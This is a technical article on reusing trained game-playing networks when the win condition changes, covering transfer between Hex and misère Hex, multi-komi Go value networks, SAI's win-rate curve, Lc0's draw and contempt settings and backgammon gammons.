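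Weaker play produces more decisive games, as the difference between one second and one minute per move shows. If Torpedo is harder to learn and its network is therefore weaker, Torpedo will look more decisive than it is, which may partly explain White's 56.8%. A weaker network is less likely to explain the large changes in piece value, since they occur in the variants that make pawns more mobile.

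### What ten networks cost

The hardware setup came from AlphaZero. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, AlphaZero's 700,000 training steps for chess took nine hours on 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) and 16 second-generation ones. Silver and colleagues give 64 second-generation TPUs instead of 16 in their 2017 preprint, which hardly affects the total. At that pace, 1 million steps would take about 13 hours, or about 64,000 chip-hours, and ten networks would take about 640,000 chip-hours.

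The actual amount of computation may have been higher. Tomašev and colleagues report that training used each self-play position 0.12 times on average, so a million batches of 4,096 would require about 34 billion positions. At 68 moves per player, the median in the classical one-minute games, that is about 250 million games per network, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero. On the same chips, each network would need about two days. Their description of simulating decades of human play "within a day" fits the lower estimate better.

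*Search-contempt* (2025), a paper on making such training cheaper, says that generating the games for an AlphaZero-like chess engine costs millions of dollars. Even $1 million for a single nine-hour run would be more than $20 per chip-hour, so the claim seems more plausible for a whole project with repeated runs.

Training now takes much less compute. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a chess network from random weights in 2.5 days on a single machine with eight consumer graphics cards. The training used 3.25 million games, less than a tenth of AlphaZero's total. At that rate, training networks for ten variants would take the same machine 25 days.

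The resulting player is strong, but it is not clear that it matches AlphaZero. With 100,000 simulations per move, it scored 53% against a version of Stockfish limited to 200,000 positions per move. The older Stockfish that AlphaZero beat in 2017 searched about 70 million positions per second.

These figures leave out the work of finding good settings, and settings found for one game may not carry over to another. Braun tried a method from KataGo that searches most moves only briefly and found it didn't suit chess, where games are shorter than in Go. He also considered tuning his chess program on small Go boards but judged the results unlikely to transfer.

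Most of this trouble did not arise in the nine variants because they keep the board, the pieces and the symmetry between the players. *Reproducing AlphaZero on Tablut* (Lees and Matiisen, 2026) describes a harder case, a historical game in which 16 attackers face a king and eight defenders. Lees and Matiisen had to give each side its own policy and value heads, and training was unstable, with the network forgetting one role as it learned the other.

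A designer comparing a few possible games can train a separate network for each. *WallZero* (2026), which applies AlphaZero to the board game WallGo, notes that researchers increasingly use such programs to assess game balance. The approach is much less practical for komi in Go, which players may change from one game to the next. Covering komi values from 0.5 to 15.5 in one-point steps would take 16 training runs for a single set of rules, which is a good reason to try fine-tuning an existing network or giving one network the komi as an input.

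## Moving a trained network to new win conditions

Fine-tuning saves work only if some of what a network learned under the old rules is still useful under the new ones. Soemers, Mella and colleagues tested this on nine board games in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021). They trained 39 networks, one for each variant of each game, and moved each network to every other variant of its game, for a total of 150 transfers.

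Each transferred network played two matches against a network trained only on the new variant. The first match tested zero-shot transfer, with the old weights unchanged. The second came after the transferred network had trained on the new variant for as long as its opponent. A score well below 50% for the transferred network in the second match indicates negative transfer, meaning that random weights would have been a better starting point than the old weights.

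Most of the 150 transfers change the size or shape of the board. Only six change the win condition and nothing else. Two of these are between ordinary Hex and misère Hex on an 11 × 11 board, and the other four change the line length needed to win the game Broken Line.

The games came from Ludii, a system that described more than 500 board games at the time. The training code came from Polygames, Facebook's open framework for AlphaZero-style learning. Each network trained for 20 hours on eight graphics processors, or 160 processor-hours, compared with perhaps 64,000 chip-hours or more for each chess-variant network. The search ran 400 simulations per move in self-play and 800 in the matches. Each match had 300 games. The search always used the new game's rules, so it scored every finished position correctly.

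### Matching the weights

A network can be moved to another game only if its inputs and outputs fit that game. Soemers and colleagues used fully convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every point of the board and so work on boards of any size. To reduce the whole board to one number, the value head uses pooling, which summarises each feature across all points.

The input consists of channels, which are grids like AlphaZero's planes. For each channel *j* in the new game, the program looks for a channel *i* in the old game that holds the same kind of data. If it finds one, it copies the weights that read this channel:

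Θ_new(k, j) = Θ_old(k, i) for every filter k in the first layer

Channels without a counterpart get weights of zero in the zero-shot test and fresh random weights before fine-tuning. The program matches the policy output channels in a similar way, and all the layers in between carry over unchanged.

Some matches are obvious, such as the channel for whose turn it is. For pieces, the program first looks for identical names. If there are none, it counts the edits needed to turn one piece's rules, as written in Ludii's game language, into the other's. When the new game has more types of piece than the old one, several new channels can receive copies of the same weights.

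Ordinary and misère Hex need none of this, because their input channels are identical. The channels show the stones of each colour, whose turn it is, whether the players have swapped sides, which cells exist and where the last two moves were. They don't encode whether connecting two sides wins or loses the game. The zero-shot test is therefore the experiment imagined at the start, in which an engineer changes the scoring code but not the network.

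In *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, a revised version of the study, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2023) argue that game descriptions like Ludii's contain information that could make zero-shot transfer more effective. But their method uses the descriptions only to match weights, and the network never receives the win condition.

### Hex and misère Hex

Without further training, the 11 × 11 Hex network won none of its 300 games of misère Hex, and the misère network won none of its 300 games of Hex. After 300 losses, each network's true chance of winning is very probably below 1%. This is unsurprising because the search rarely reaches the end of a game on a board this size and otherwise relies on a network trained for the opposite goal.

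But a score of 0% doesn't show that the old knowledge was worse than no knowledge. In a companion paper, *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) matched a Hex network trained for 20 hours against plain MCTS, which evaluated positions with random playouts instead of a network. Plain MCTS lost every game, even with 20 times as many simulations per move. So a player with no learned knowledge can also score 0% against a trained opponent. A match at misère Hex between the Hex network and plain MCTS would have tested whether the old knowledge was worse than none.

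A network can also win no games when the goal stays the same. In Breakthrough, where players race to get a piece across the board, a network trained on a 6 × 6 board won no games on the 8 × 8 board. Hex is more informative about the effect of changing the goal because its networks coped with some changes of board. The network trained on the 11 × 11 board won every game on the 19 × 19 board without any training on that board, but it won none on the 11 × 11 board when the goal was reversed.

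The 19 × 19 result looks better than it is because the opponent had learned little in its 20 hours of training. That opponent also lost 91.67% of its games to a network from the 7 × 7 board. Larger boards slow the network and the game code and make games longer, so 20 hours allows less training. But a network can still beat serious opposition on a changed board. Facebook AI's *Open-sourcing Polygames, a new framework for training AI bots through self-play* reports that a Hex network trained on 13 × 13 won on the 19 × 19 board, "a first for a bot".

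Fine-tuning changed the misère result. After 20 more hours of training, this time on misère Hex, the 11 × 11 Hex network won 98.33% of its games against the network trained only on misère Hex. The misère network, fine-tuned on ordinary Hex, won 45.33% of its games against the network trained only on ordinary Hex.

Soemers and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning after randomizing the last convolutional layers before the policy and value heads. They hoped that a less biased policy would produce better training games at the start. The table shows both sets of results for all the Hex boards. The misère board was always 11 × 11.

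| Board for ordinary Hex | Hex to misère | Hex to misère, final layers reset | Misère to Hex | Misère to Hex, final layers reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 56.67% | 87.33% | 47.67% | 47.00% |
| 9 × 9 | 93.67% | 96.33% | 39.00% | 37.67% |
| 11 × 11 | 98.33% | 93.00% | 45.33% | 41.00% |
| 13 × 13 | 57.33% | 73.33% | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| 19 × 19 | 3.33% | 0.67% | 21.67% | 84.00% |

### What carried over

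The network could probably reuse its knowledge of the board but not its evaluation of positions. Under either win condition, a player needs to know which groups of stones are connected, which connections an opponent can still cut and which cells no longer matter. This knowledge helps a player complete a chain in ordinary Hex, and avoid completing one while forcing the opponent to do so in misère Hex.

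The runs with reset layers support this. The reset erased the final layers, which turn features of the position into moves and values, yet the 11 × 11 network still won 93% of its misère games afterwards. Most of the advantage must therefore come from earlier layers. The slightly higher score without the reset suggests that 20 hours of training was enough to overwrite whatever was wrong in the old final layers.

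Longer training alone doesn't seem to explain the transferred network's advantage, although it had trained for 40 hours in total and its opponent for only 20. The misère network that moved to Hex also had 40 hours of training but showed no gain. It won 136 of 300 games (45.33%), which could easily happen between equally strong players.

Another part of the study provides a better check on the effect of the extra training hours. Soemers and colleagues also moved networks to misère Hex from Diagonal Hex, in which two cells count as connected only if a single edge of the grid joins a corner of one to a corner of the other. These networks had the same 40 hours of training and faced the same opponent, but the best of them scored only 53.33%. Spending the first 20 hours on ordinary Hex was evidently far more useful than spending them on a game with different connections.

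The comparison is still unfair as a measure of total training time, because the opponent should have trained on misère Hex for 40 hours. But someone who already has a Hex network and wants a misère one doesn't need to repeat the first 20 hours, so for them the published comparison is the relevant one.

The difference between the two directions is harder to explain. Misère Hex may be slower to learn from scratch. Since the losing side can prolong a game to 121 moves, early moves may have little visible effect on the result. Ordinary Hex may be easy enough that 20 hours brings a small network close to its limit, in which case a head start would not show.

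The misère network may also have been weak. Soemers and colleagues trained only one network from scratch on misère Hex, and it was the opponent in every match in the two "Hex to misère" columns. If that training run went badly, all the scores in those columns are too high. The 100% scores in the opposite direction on the 13 × 13 board show how much a weak opponent can matter. The opponent in those matches had also lost every game to the 9 × 9 and 11 × 11 Hex networks before they had trained on the 13 × 13 board.

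### When the old network gets in the way

The 19 × 19 Hex network, however, showed clear negative transfer to misère Hex. After 20 hours of training on the new game, it won only 3.33% of its games against a network that had trained on misère Hex for the same time from random weights.

The change of board size can't be the whole reason. When Soemers and colleagues fine-tuned the same network on ordinary 11 × 11 Hex, it scored 44.67%, so it could adapt to the smaller board within 20 hours when the goal stayed the same. The network's final layers weren't the cause either, because resetting them lowered the misère score to 0.67%.

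The network was already weak, as its losses on its own board show, so it may have had little useful knowledge to transfer. That would explain why the earlier training didn't help, but not why the network ended up so much worse than one trained from scratch. Perhaps its early layers had settled on features that were hard to unlearn, or its first misère games were so one-sided that it learned very little from them. The match results are consistent with both explanations.

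Many other failures involved networks trained on Diagonal Hex. Before fine-tuning, these networks won no games of ordinary Hex on any board except 19 × 19, where the opponent was weak. After fine-tuning, 12 of the 30 transfers to Hex and misère Hex still scored below 30%, including two that scored zero.

Soemers and colleagues suggest two possible causes. The connection rules may be too different, so that even what the network learned about the board is misleading. A filter trained to detect connected stones in Diagonal Hex detects the wrong pairs in Hex. Or the value head may mispredict outcomes, because some versions of Diagonal Hex often end in ties, which are impossible in Hex.

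These failures also show how much the results vary from run to run. Soemers and colleagues fine-tuned the Diagonal Hex networks a second time after adjusting their layer widths to match the opponent's. But networks for Diagonal Hex and Hex both have 222,464 parameters, so there should have been nothing to adjust, and the second set of runs is in effect a repeat of the first.

| Diagonal Hex board | To 11 × 11 Hex, first run | Second run | To 11 × 11 misère Hex, first run | Second run |
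|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 15.33% | 56.33% | 48.67% | 8.67% |
| 9 × 9 | 19.00% | 42.00% | 53.33% | 40.00% |
| 11 × 11 | 6.33% | 42.33% | 23.00% | 20.67% |
| 13 × 13 | 5.33% | 8.33% | 0.67% | 1.33% |
| 19 × 19 | 28.67% | 28.33% | 1.67% | 2.00% |

Chance in a 300-game match moves a score by about three percentage points, so the jump from 15% to 56% must come from erratic training. Any single score from this study, including the 98.33% for misère Hex, could therefore have been quite different.

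All eight transfers to misère Hex from boards between 7 × 7 and 13 × 13 scored above 50%, with and without the reset. Both transfers from 19 × 19 boards failed. None of the ten transfers from Diagonal Hex to misère Hex gave a clear advantage.

### Ties and weak opponents

The four Broken Line variants require diagonal lines of three or four stones on a hexagonal board, or of five or six on a 9 × 9 square board. After fine-tuning, all 12 transfers between them scored between 46.67% and 50.83%, which on its own suggests that every kind of transfer succeeded.

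The paper doesn't say how ties were scored, but each must have counted as half a win, because the network trained on lines of four scored 0.17% at lines of six, which is half a game out of 300. Two networks that tied every game would therefore both score 50%. If lines of five or six are hard to force against a competent defender, most games may have been ties, and any moderate difference in strength would then not show up in the scores. Hex doesn't have this problem because it can't end in a tie.

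The zero-shot scores are more informative. The network trained on lines of five scored 49.67% at lines of six, and the network trained on lines of six scored 47.17% at lines of five. Ties may have raised these scores, but the opponents could beat a bad player, since the network for lines of four lost to the one for lines of six in nearly every game. The networks for five and six were at least competitive under each other's goal. This makes sense because building or blocking a line of six takes much the same moves as building or blocking a line of five.

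On the hexagonal board, a difference of one stone mattered much more. The network trained on lines of three scored 5.67% at lines of four, while the network trained on lines of four scored 19.33% at lines of three. This gap is plausible, since every line of four contains a line of three, while a player trained to stop at three has no reason to plan for a fourth stone. How well an old network copes with a small change of goal therefore depends on whether the old and new goals favour the same moves.

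High scores can also mislead when the opponent is weak. In the most striking zero-shot result between different games, a network trained on minishogi, a small version of shogi, won 97% of its full-size shogi games against the network trained on full-size shogi. But a network trained on Hasami Shogi, which has only one type of piece per player, won 52.67% against the same opponent. The shogi network had clearly learned very little in 20 hours, so beating it does not show much skill at shogi.

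In a short summary of the revised study, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2024) suggest treating any zero-shot score substantially above 0% as some degree of success. That standard is reasonable against a strong opponent but far too generous against the shogi network.

These results come from small networks and short training. Soemers and colleagues state in the companion paper that they were not trying to reach superhuman strength. A larger network might learn more general features that transfer better, or it might become more specialised after millions of games under one rule and take longer to adapt. The Hex experiments don't show which would happen, so the 20 hours shouldn't be taken as an estimate for an engine like AlphaZero.

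### A chess network on Chess960 and Horde

Chess has many variants, but they often change several things at once. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a chess network on two variants without retraining. One changes only the starting position, while the other also changes one side's goal.

Their network is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with about 270 million parameters, roughly 1,200 times as many as the Hex networks have. It learned by imitation instead of self-play. Mészáros and colleagues trained it to predict the move that the engine Stockfish preferred in each of more than 500 million positions from online games. It has no value head and uses no search, so the new rules can't affect its play through scoring code, as they can in an AlphaZero-style program. The test therefore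 shows how well the old policy handles the new rules by itself.

The network could choose illegal moves but rarely did. In tournament games, 99.92% of its moves were legal in ordinary chess, 99.36% in Chess960 and 95.96% in Horde. Mészáros and colleagues treat this as evidence that the network learned how the pieces move instead of memorising positions. For an AlphaZero-style program, legality matters less than the quality of the moves, since its code removes illegal moves anyway.

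Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back rank and keeps the rest of the game, including checkmate as the goal. Handicap stones in Go and piece odds in chess also change the starting position but not the goal. The trained network's value estimate is still based on the right goal, but the network has to apply it to unfamiliar positions.

The network played 100 games against each of five weakened versions of Stockfish. In ordinary chess, it finished third out of the six players, ahead of Stockfish's levels 0, 1 and 2. In Chess960, it finished fifth and beat only level 0. Full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, which made the test easier because the network never had to play the opening, the part of the game least familiar to it.

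The network's drop in Chess960 disappeared against the public on Lichess, where it was rated 1550 in ordinary chess and 1571 in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also get worse in Chess960 because they too rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, whereas Stockfish searches the same way in both games.

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still wins by checkmate, but Black wins by capturing every white piece. A network trained on standard chess therefore faces a new win condition only when it plays Black, which starts with the standard pieces.

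Stockfish can't play Horde, so the opponents were weakened versions of Fairy-Stockfish, which supports chess variants. The network came last by a wide margin. On Lichess, it reached a rating of 1178, better than 8.4% of Horde players.

Mészáros and colleagues conclude that the network plays better with the new goal than with the horde of pawns. The evidence for this is weaker than their text suggests. They write that the network won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black. But their results table shows 205 losses as Black, and there were no draws, so the network won 45 of those games. The 76 is the total for both colours.

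Black also had the easier task, winning 613 of the 1,000 games that the Fairy-Stockfish versions played among themselves. That alone may explain why the network won 18% of its games as Black and 12% as White.

They also write that the network, when playing Black, learns that capturing pieces is advantageous. But its weights did not change during these games, so it must have learned this habit from ordinary chess. The habit helps here because Black has to capture everything. In a misère version of chess, where the aim might be to lose one's pieces, it would make the network play very badly.

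Horde isolates the effect of a changed goal less well than misère Hex does. Even when the network plays Black, it faces an army it has never seen, so its poor results can't be attributed to the new goal alone. A match between a classical network and one trained for Stalemate=win would come much closer to isolating the goal's effect, but the study of chess variants didn't include one.

### Learning a variant from human games

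A network can also learn a chess variant from people who already play it. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (Czech, Willig and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that learned crazyhouse this way. In crazyhouse, players may put captured pieces back on the board as their own. The goal is still checkmate, but the extra moves make the game considerably more complex.

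Their program, CrazyAra, combines a network with MCTS. The network trained for a day and a half on 569,537 human games and then predicted 60.4% of human moves correctly. CrazyAra beat Justin Tan, the 2017 crazyhouse world champion, four games to one. It also beat 12 of the 13 programs from a computer championship that year. For a later version, CrazyAraFish, Czech and colleagues fine-tuned the network on games played by engines, which were better than the human games but followed the same rules.

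Human games gave CrazyAra both sensible moves to imitate and results scored under the right win condition, so it did not have to start self-play from random moves. This method only works for variants that many people already play, because a newly invented win condition has no human games to train on.

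## Networks whose outputs can be re-weighted for a new komi or scoring rule

A win rate at one komi does not determine the win rate at another, because it contains no information about how large the wins and losses will be. Several programs therefore predict more than one number. When the objective changes, they read a different output or combine the outputs in a new way, without changing the network's weights. The score network in the komi example worked this way. It relied on forecasts based on play under the old rules, as real programs do to different degrees.

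### Forty-one win rates from one game

In *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017), Wu, Wu and colleagues gave their value network 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5 in one-point steps. A negative komi is a bonus for Black. They used the network in CGI, a Go program that, like AlphaGo Lee, averaged the value network's estimates with the results of rollouts.

One finished game provides a label for every output. If Black finishes *n* points ahead on the board, the outputs for every komi below *n* are trained on a win for Black, and those for every komi above *n* on a loss. A 3-point lead gives 16 wins (komi −12.5 to 2.5) and 25 losses (3.5 to 27.5). The program has to play every game to the end, since a resignation shows who won but not by how much. Generating 30 million self-play games took about three weeks on four graphics processors, and training a network on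 them took another two weeks. Without the extra outputs, each new komi would have required its own networks.

In one position from a human game, the network gave Black a 68% chance of winning at komi 0.5, 34% at 7.5 and 27% at 9.5. The difference between two outputs is the predicted probability that Black's lead falls between those komi values, so a lead of 8 or 9 points had a probability of about 7%. This 7% is the part of the correction that comes from rescoring old games when komi rises from 7.5 to 9.5. The outputs for 7.5 and 8.5 were almost identical because a lead of exactly 8 is rare. The board has 361 points, so the lead is odd when every point belongs to a player, and only 1.5% of the self-play games ended with an even lead.

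The extra outputs also made the program stronger at the ordinary komi of 7.5, where it won 60.4% of 500 games against the same program with a single-output network. The gain probably has little to do with komi itself, because Wu and colleagues also trained a single-output network that predicted who would own each point of the board at the end, and it did about equally well. The network with both additions won 67.6%. A margin or a map of territory gives a network more information about a game than the winner alone, so either should help it learn.

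Choosing the right output matters little if the komi is only slightly different. To get positions where the komi would be decisive, Wu and colleagues took 2,630 human games that Black had won by half a point at komi 6.5 and went back ten moves from the end. The program then played on against itself, with one side using the 6.5 output and the other the 7.5 output. The side with the correct komi won only 51.5% of the games. Both sides' rollouts used the correct komi, so they could often lead to the right move even with the wrong output.

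In games played at komi 0.5, the network's output for that komi was at first less accurate than its output for 7.5. Wu and colleagues compared the predictions with the results of 10,000 human games. At the start of a game, the 0.5 output gave Black a 63% chance of winning, which is plausible for equal players because White gets a smaller bonus. But Black won only 39.9% of the games, since people use komi 0.5 when White is the stronger player, often by one rank. The 0.5 output used the right utilities, but its early forecasts didn't account for this difference in skill. The 7.5 output started near 50%, which happened to be closer to the actual results. After about 150 moves, when the position reflected the difference in skill, the 0.5 output became more accurate.

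### Changing the komi during a game

With a win rate for every komi, a program can also pretend that the komi is different from the real one. This helps in handicap games. When White starts far behind, every move has a win rate near zero, and the search can hardly tell good moves from bad ones. Wu and colleagues let the program look for a komi *k* at which the game is roughly even, with a win rate between 45% and 55%. The search then uses

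k₀ + r · (k − k₀), where r = 1 / (1 + exp(8 · (i/361 − 0.45)))

Here k₀ is the real komi and *i* is the move number. The factor r is about 0.97 at the start, 0.5 at move 162 and 0.05 at move 300, so the program returns to its real objective as the game goes on.

The table shows how often CGI won as White against an older version of itself, with 250 games per figure. A one-stone handicap means only that komi is 0.5. The last column uses an older method, which sets komi from the average rollout score.

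| Handicap | Real komi throughout | Komi set from the 41 outputs | Komi set from rollout scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stone | 74.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| Two stones | 50.0% | 57.2% | 58.0% |
| Three stones | 30.4% | 41.6% | 38.0% |
| Four stones | 10.8% | 18.4% | 22.0% |

Chance would not easily explain the gains at three and four stones, though it could account for the differences between the two methods. Both methods needed the extra outputs. With a single-output network, where only the rollouts could use the adjusted komi, each won just 10.4% of games at four stones.

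Golois is a smaller version of the same design. Cazenave describes its value network in *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go*. Each of the network's nine outputs predicts whether Black will finish above or below a different final score. The program uses one output at komi 7.5 and another at 0.5. A one-point change in Black's score changes the lead by two points, so nine outputs are enough for komi values from 0.5 to 15.5. Golois reached 8 dan, a high amateur rank, on the KGS Go server, where most of its games had a handicap. Cazenave didn't test how much the extra outputs contributed to its rank.

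### SAI: the win rate as a curve

Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, replaced the list of win rates with a curve. SAI is based on Leela Zero, an open-source version of AlphaGo Zero. Its value head has two outputs, α and β, from which the program calculates the win rate of the player to move at any komi:

win rate = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (α + k + x)))

The number *k* is the komi from that player's point of view, positive for White and negative for Black, and *x* is any further hypothetical bonus. α is the player's expected lead on the board, so the win rate is 50% when the komi cancels it. β sets how steeply the win rate changes with each point. Near the end of a game, when a single point decides the result, β can reach about 10. On an empty 19 × 19 board, β could be as low as 0.01 for a very weak player.

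Suppose Black is to move and the network estimates that Black leads by α = 6 points before komi. At komi 7.5, Black is 1.5 points short. With β = 0.5, Black's win rate is 1/(1 + e^0.75), or 32%. Lowering komi to 5.5 raises it to 56%. If the position is nearly settled and β is 3, the same change in komi raises Black's win rate from 1% to 82%. In each case, the win rates at both komi values come from a single network evaluation of the position.

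### Why SAI's games branch

Each training game gives only one bit of information, a win or a loss at one komi. Many combinations of α and β fit that result equally well, so SAI must be trained on games from similar positions at different komi values. Games that start from an empty board with a komi of 30 would not help much, because one side would be lost from the first move and the play would be unnatural.

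SAI therefore plays a normal game, then returns to some of the positions in it, picking each with a small probability (2% in the later 9 × 9 version). It starts a new game from each chosen position, with a komi that makes the position even according to the current network. If Black was 20 points ahead, the new game might have a komi of 20.5, and Black has to fight for points that didn't matter before. On the 9 × 9 board, SAI trained on two complete games for every game started partway through.

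*SAI* (Morandin, Amato and colleagues, 2019), a sequel on 9 × 9 Go, objects to labelling many komi values from one game. This method takes less computation, but the paper calls training 41 win rates on a single game "not a robust approach". One of the two reasons given in the group's 2018 paper is that the method only works if self-play converges to perfect play for score, whereas SAI only requires players to become good at winning. For example, if Black leads by 12 points on the board at komi 7.5, Black may give up 4 points to make the win safe. The finished game then counts as a loss at komi 9.5, although Black could have won at that komi by playing for it.

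This objection is sound. The 41 outputs provide only the first part of the correction for a new komi. SAI also provides some of the second part, because it is trained partly on games in which both sides play for the new komi.

The other reason, that the shortcut doesn't allow an estimate of β, is less convincing. The spread of final margins across many games would give an estimate, though it would describe players at the old komi. Neither group matched the two designs against each other, so how much worse the shortcut performs in practice is unknown.

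SAI's two-parameter curve can't represent two steps with a flat stretch between them, but the 41 outputs can. In the worked example, Black's true chance of winning after move A is 1 up to komi 7.5, 0.7 from 8.5 to 19.5, and zero above that. The best SAI can do is lower β to indicate that the lead is uncertain.

In one position on the 7 × 7 board, Black was 13 points ahead, but a player who misjudged a group of stones would think the lead was 49 or 5. Thirteen SAI networks estimated an average lead of 12.5 points, with a standard deviation of 6. Their average β was only 0.57, compared with 2.9 in a simple position. The low β is a useful warning that the lead is uncertain, but it doesn't show which leads are possible.

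### How SAI plays with a handicap

Perfect play on a 7 × 7 board is known to give Black a 9-point lead, so the networks' estimates can be checked. The best networks estimated α at about 9 for the empty board. In nearly finished positions, their estimates were typically within half a point of the true score. Morandin and colleagues could not reach this accuracy without branching.

On the 9 × 9 board, they tested three strong networks against themselves and against three weaker networks. They judged even the weakest to be better than a strong amateur. The strong networks started with a penalty of up to 8 points relative to a komi of 7.5. The table gives the strong networks' average share of wins, with equal numbers of games as Black and White.

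| Penalty in points | Against itself | Slightly weaker opponent | Weaker opponent | Weakest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.0% | 72.0% | 81.3% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 22.8% | 52.5% | 84.0% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 14.7% | 23.6% | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| 6 | 6.2% | 8.3% | 50.6% | 64.4% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 2.1% | 5.6% | 16.4% |

A strong network could give the weakest opponent 6 points and still win most games. But a network trained only at komi 7.5 might also have managed this, because weak opponents lose points whatever the komi is. The experiment should have included such a network as a control but didn't.

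A match against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength, provides limited but more direct evidence. Morandin and colleagues increased the penalty by two points after each SAI win. SAI won as White at komi 7.5, 5.5 and 3.5, lost at 1.5, and then won as Black at 13.5. In the fourth game, Oh repeated his moves from the third, and SAI replied as before until move 16, when it chose a different move from the same position. A network with a single win rate and no komi input would have changed its move only through random variation in the search. The change is what SAI's design predicts, though it is only one move in one game.

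### Playing for a large margin

Programs that maximise only their chance of winning often give away points once they are ahead, because the win-rate curve is nearly flat when the lead is large. If β is 0.5, a player who leads by 8 points after komi has a win rate of 98.2%, and a move that wastes a point lowers it to 97.1%. If the program evaluates the position with an 8-point penalty, the same mistake lowers the win rate from 50% to 38%, a drop the search will easily detect.

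SAI averages its curve of win probability against komi over a range of imaginary penalties when it is ahead, or bonuses when it is behind. Two settings, λ and μ, fix the ends of the range, where 0 stands for the actual komi and 1 for the komi at which the current position would be even. SAI plays normally when both are 0, but when both are 1 it treats every position as even and tries to gain every point it can. KataGo pursues a similar aim by adding a bonus for its predicted score to its chance of winning.

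Playing White against the weakest opponent, the three strong networks normally won 97.2% of their games, by an average of 7.5 points. With λ = 1 and μ = 0, they still won 96.5%, and their average winning margin rose to 16.6 points. With both settings at 1, the margin rose to about 31 points, but they won only 80.8% of their games. These margins are averaged over wins only, so they don't reflect the games lost under the greedier settings.

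The settings weakened play much more against an equal opponent. The networks normally won 30% of their games as Black against themselves, but under 1% with both settings at 1. A player who is behind but plays as if the game were even has no reason to take the risks needed to catch up. Morandin and colleagues recovered most of the lost wins by turning the settings on only when the estimated win rate was above 50%. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.5, Black then won 26.8% of games, compared with less than 1% when the settings were always on.

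They also asked two strong amateurs to judge 40 anonymous games, 20 won by SAI and 20 by Leela Zero, all against the same weak network. SAI won its games by an average of 16 points and Leela Zero by 6.3. Each sample came from a set of 200 games. Leela Zero had won all of its games, and SAI, with its high-score settings, had won 194.

SAI mostly used settings at or near zero during training, so it played for large margins almost entirely by combining learned outputs in a new way.

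### Draws and contempt in Leela Chess Zero

Chess has no score margin to predict, but a game can end in a win, a draw or a loss. A single expected value of 0 can mean a certain draw or an equal chance of winning and losing. The open-source program Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) has predicted a separate probability for each result since February 2019. Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) gives the example of a championship game that the network rated as a dead draw from very early on.

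If W, D and L are the three probabilities for White, the search can use the value

W − L + d · D

where d is the worth of a draw to White. According to Lc0's *Engine parameters*, the default is 0, the normal rule, and −1 gives Armageddon scoring. In an Armageddon game, used to break ties, a draw counts as a win for Black.

Suppose White can choose between a quiet move with win, draw and loss probabilities of 0.10, 0.88 and 0.02, and a sharp move with probabilities of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25. When a draw is worth 0, the quiet move is better, with a value of 0.08 against 0.05. If a draw counts as a loss for White (d = −1), the values become −0.80 and −0.40, so White should play the sharp move.

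Lc0 (2023) reports that changing the value of a draw had little effect on the program's choice of openings. If all reasonable openings are about equally likely to end in a draw, the change shifts their values by about the same amount without changing their order. The forecasts may also be inaccurate, since they come from games in which White was content with a draw. Lc0 instead attributes the poor results in Armageddon games to White having too little chance of beating a strong modern engine from the starting position.

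The draw score changes only the utilities, while contempt, in the form that Lc0 introduced in version 0.30, changes the predicted probabilities of a win, draw and loss. Chess players use the word "contempt" for avoiding draws against weaker opponents. In Lc0, the user enters an assumed Elo advantage, and the program adjusts the probabilities to match. The user can also set the playing strength to simulate, because weaker players draw less often than the network's self-play games suggest. Lc0's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) adds that a given Elo difference has less effect when this simulated strength is higher.

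Contempt thus addresses the kind of error the Go network made at komi 0.5, where it forecast a game between equals although White was stronger. For a game that White must win, Lc0 recommends using both settings together, with a draw score of −1 and the actual rating difference, plus 30 to 100 Elo in Armageddon games, depending on how much extra thinking time White has. But the adjustment is a general formula with a few numbers from the user, so it can't identify the particular positions in which a weaker opponent will make mistakes.

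Re-weighting the outputs does not change the policy head. The Lc0 project therefore advises users to let the search visit at least 10,000 positions, more than twelve times the number of simulations AlphaZero ran per move in training. Otherwise, a risky move to which the policy head gives a low probability may receive too few visits for its higher value to affect which move is chosen.

### Gammons in backgammon

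Backgammon programs used the same idea decades earlier. A player who wins before the opponent has removed any pieces from the board scores a gammon, worth two points instead of one. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, which learned by self-play at IBM in the early 1990s, had separate outputs for plain wins and gammons for each side. How much a gammon is worth depends on the score of the match. Suppose a player needs two more points, an equally strong opponent needs one, and nobody can double the stakes. A gammon wins the match, a plain win ties the score, and any loss loses the match, so the player's chance of winning the match is the probability of a gammon plus half the probability of a plain win. A position with 20% gammons and 30% plain wins gives a 35% chance, and one with 30% gammons and 16% plain wins gives 38%. If both players need only one point, gammons are irrelevant and the first position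 is better, with a 50% chance compared with 46%. The same forecasts can be used in both cases, although the players would take different risks in each.

### What re-weighting can't change

Re-weighting works only if the new objective depends on outcomes the network already predicts. In capture Go, a beginners' game, the first player to capture a stone wins. A forecast of final territory can't be used to predict the winner, because games with the same margin can have different winners. Lc0's win, draw and loss probabilities can't be re-weighted for Stalemate=win either, since none of them covers stalemates alone. Someone could add an output for stalemates and train it on old games, since the records show how each game ended. But this would require further training, and the output would learn from games between players who had no reason to aim for stalemate.

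Even when a network predicts the relevant kind of outcome, the new komi can fall outside its range. Wu and colleagues tested no more than four handicap stones because each stone is worth about 7 points and their network's outputs stopped at 27.5 points. SAI's curve has no such limit, but its win rate at an extreme komi is an extrapolation unless some training games branched at that komi.

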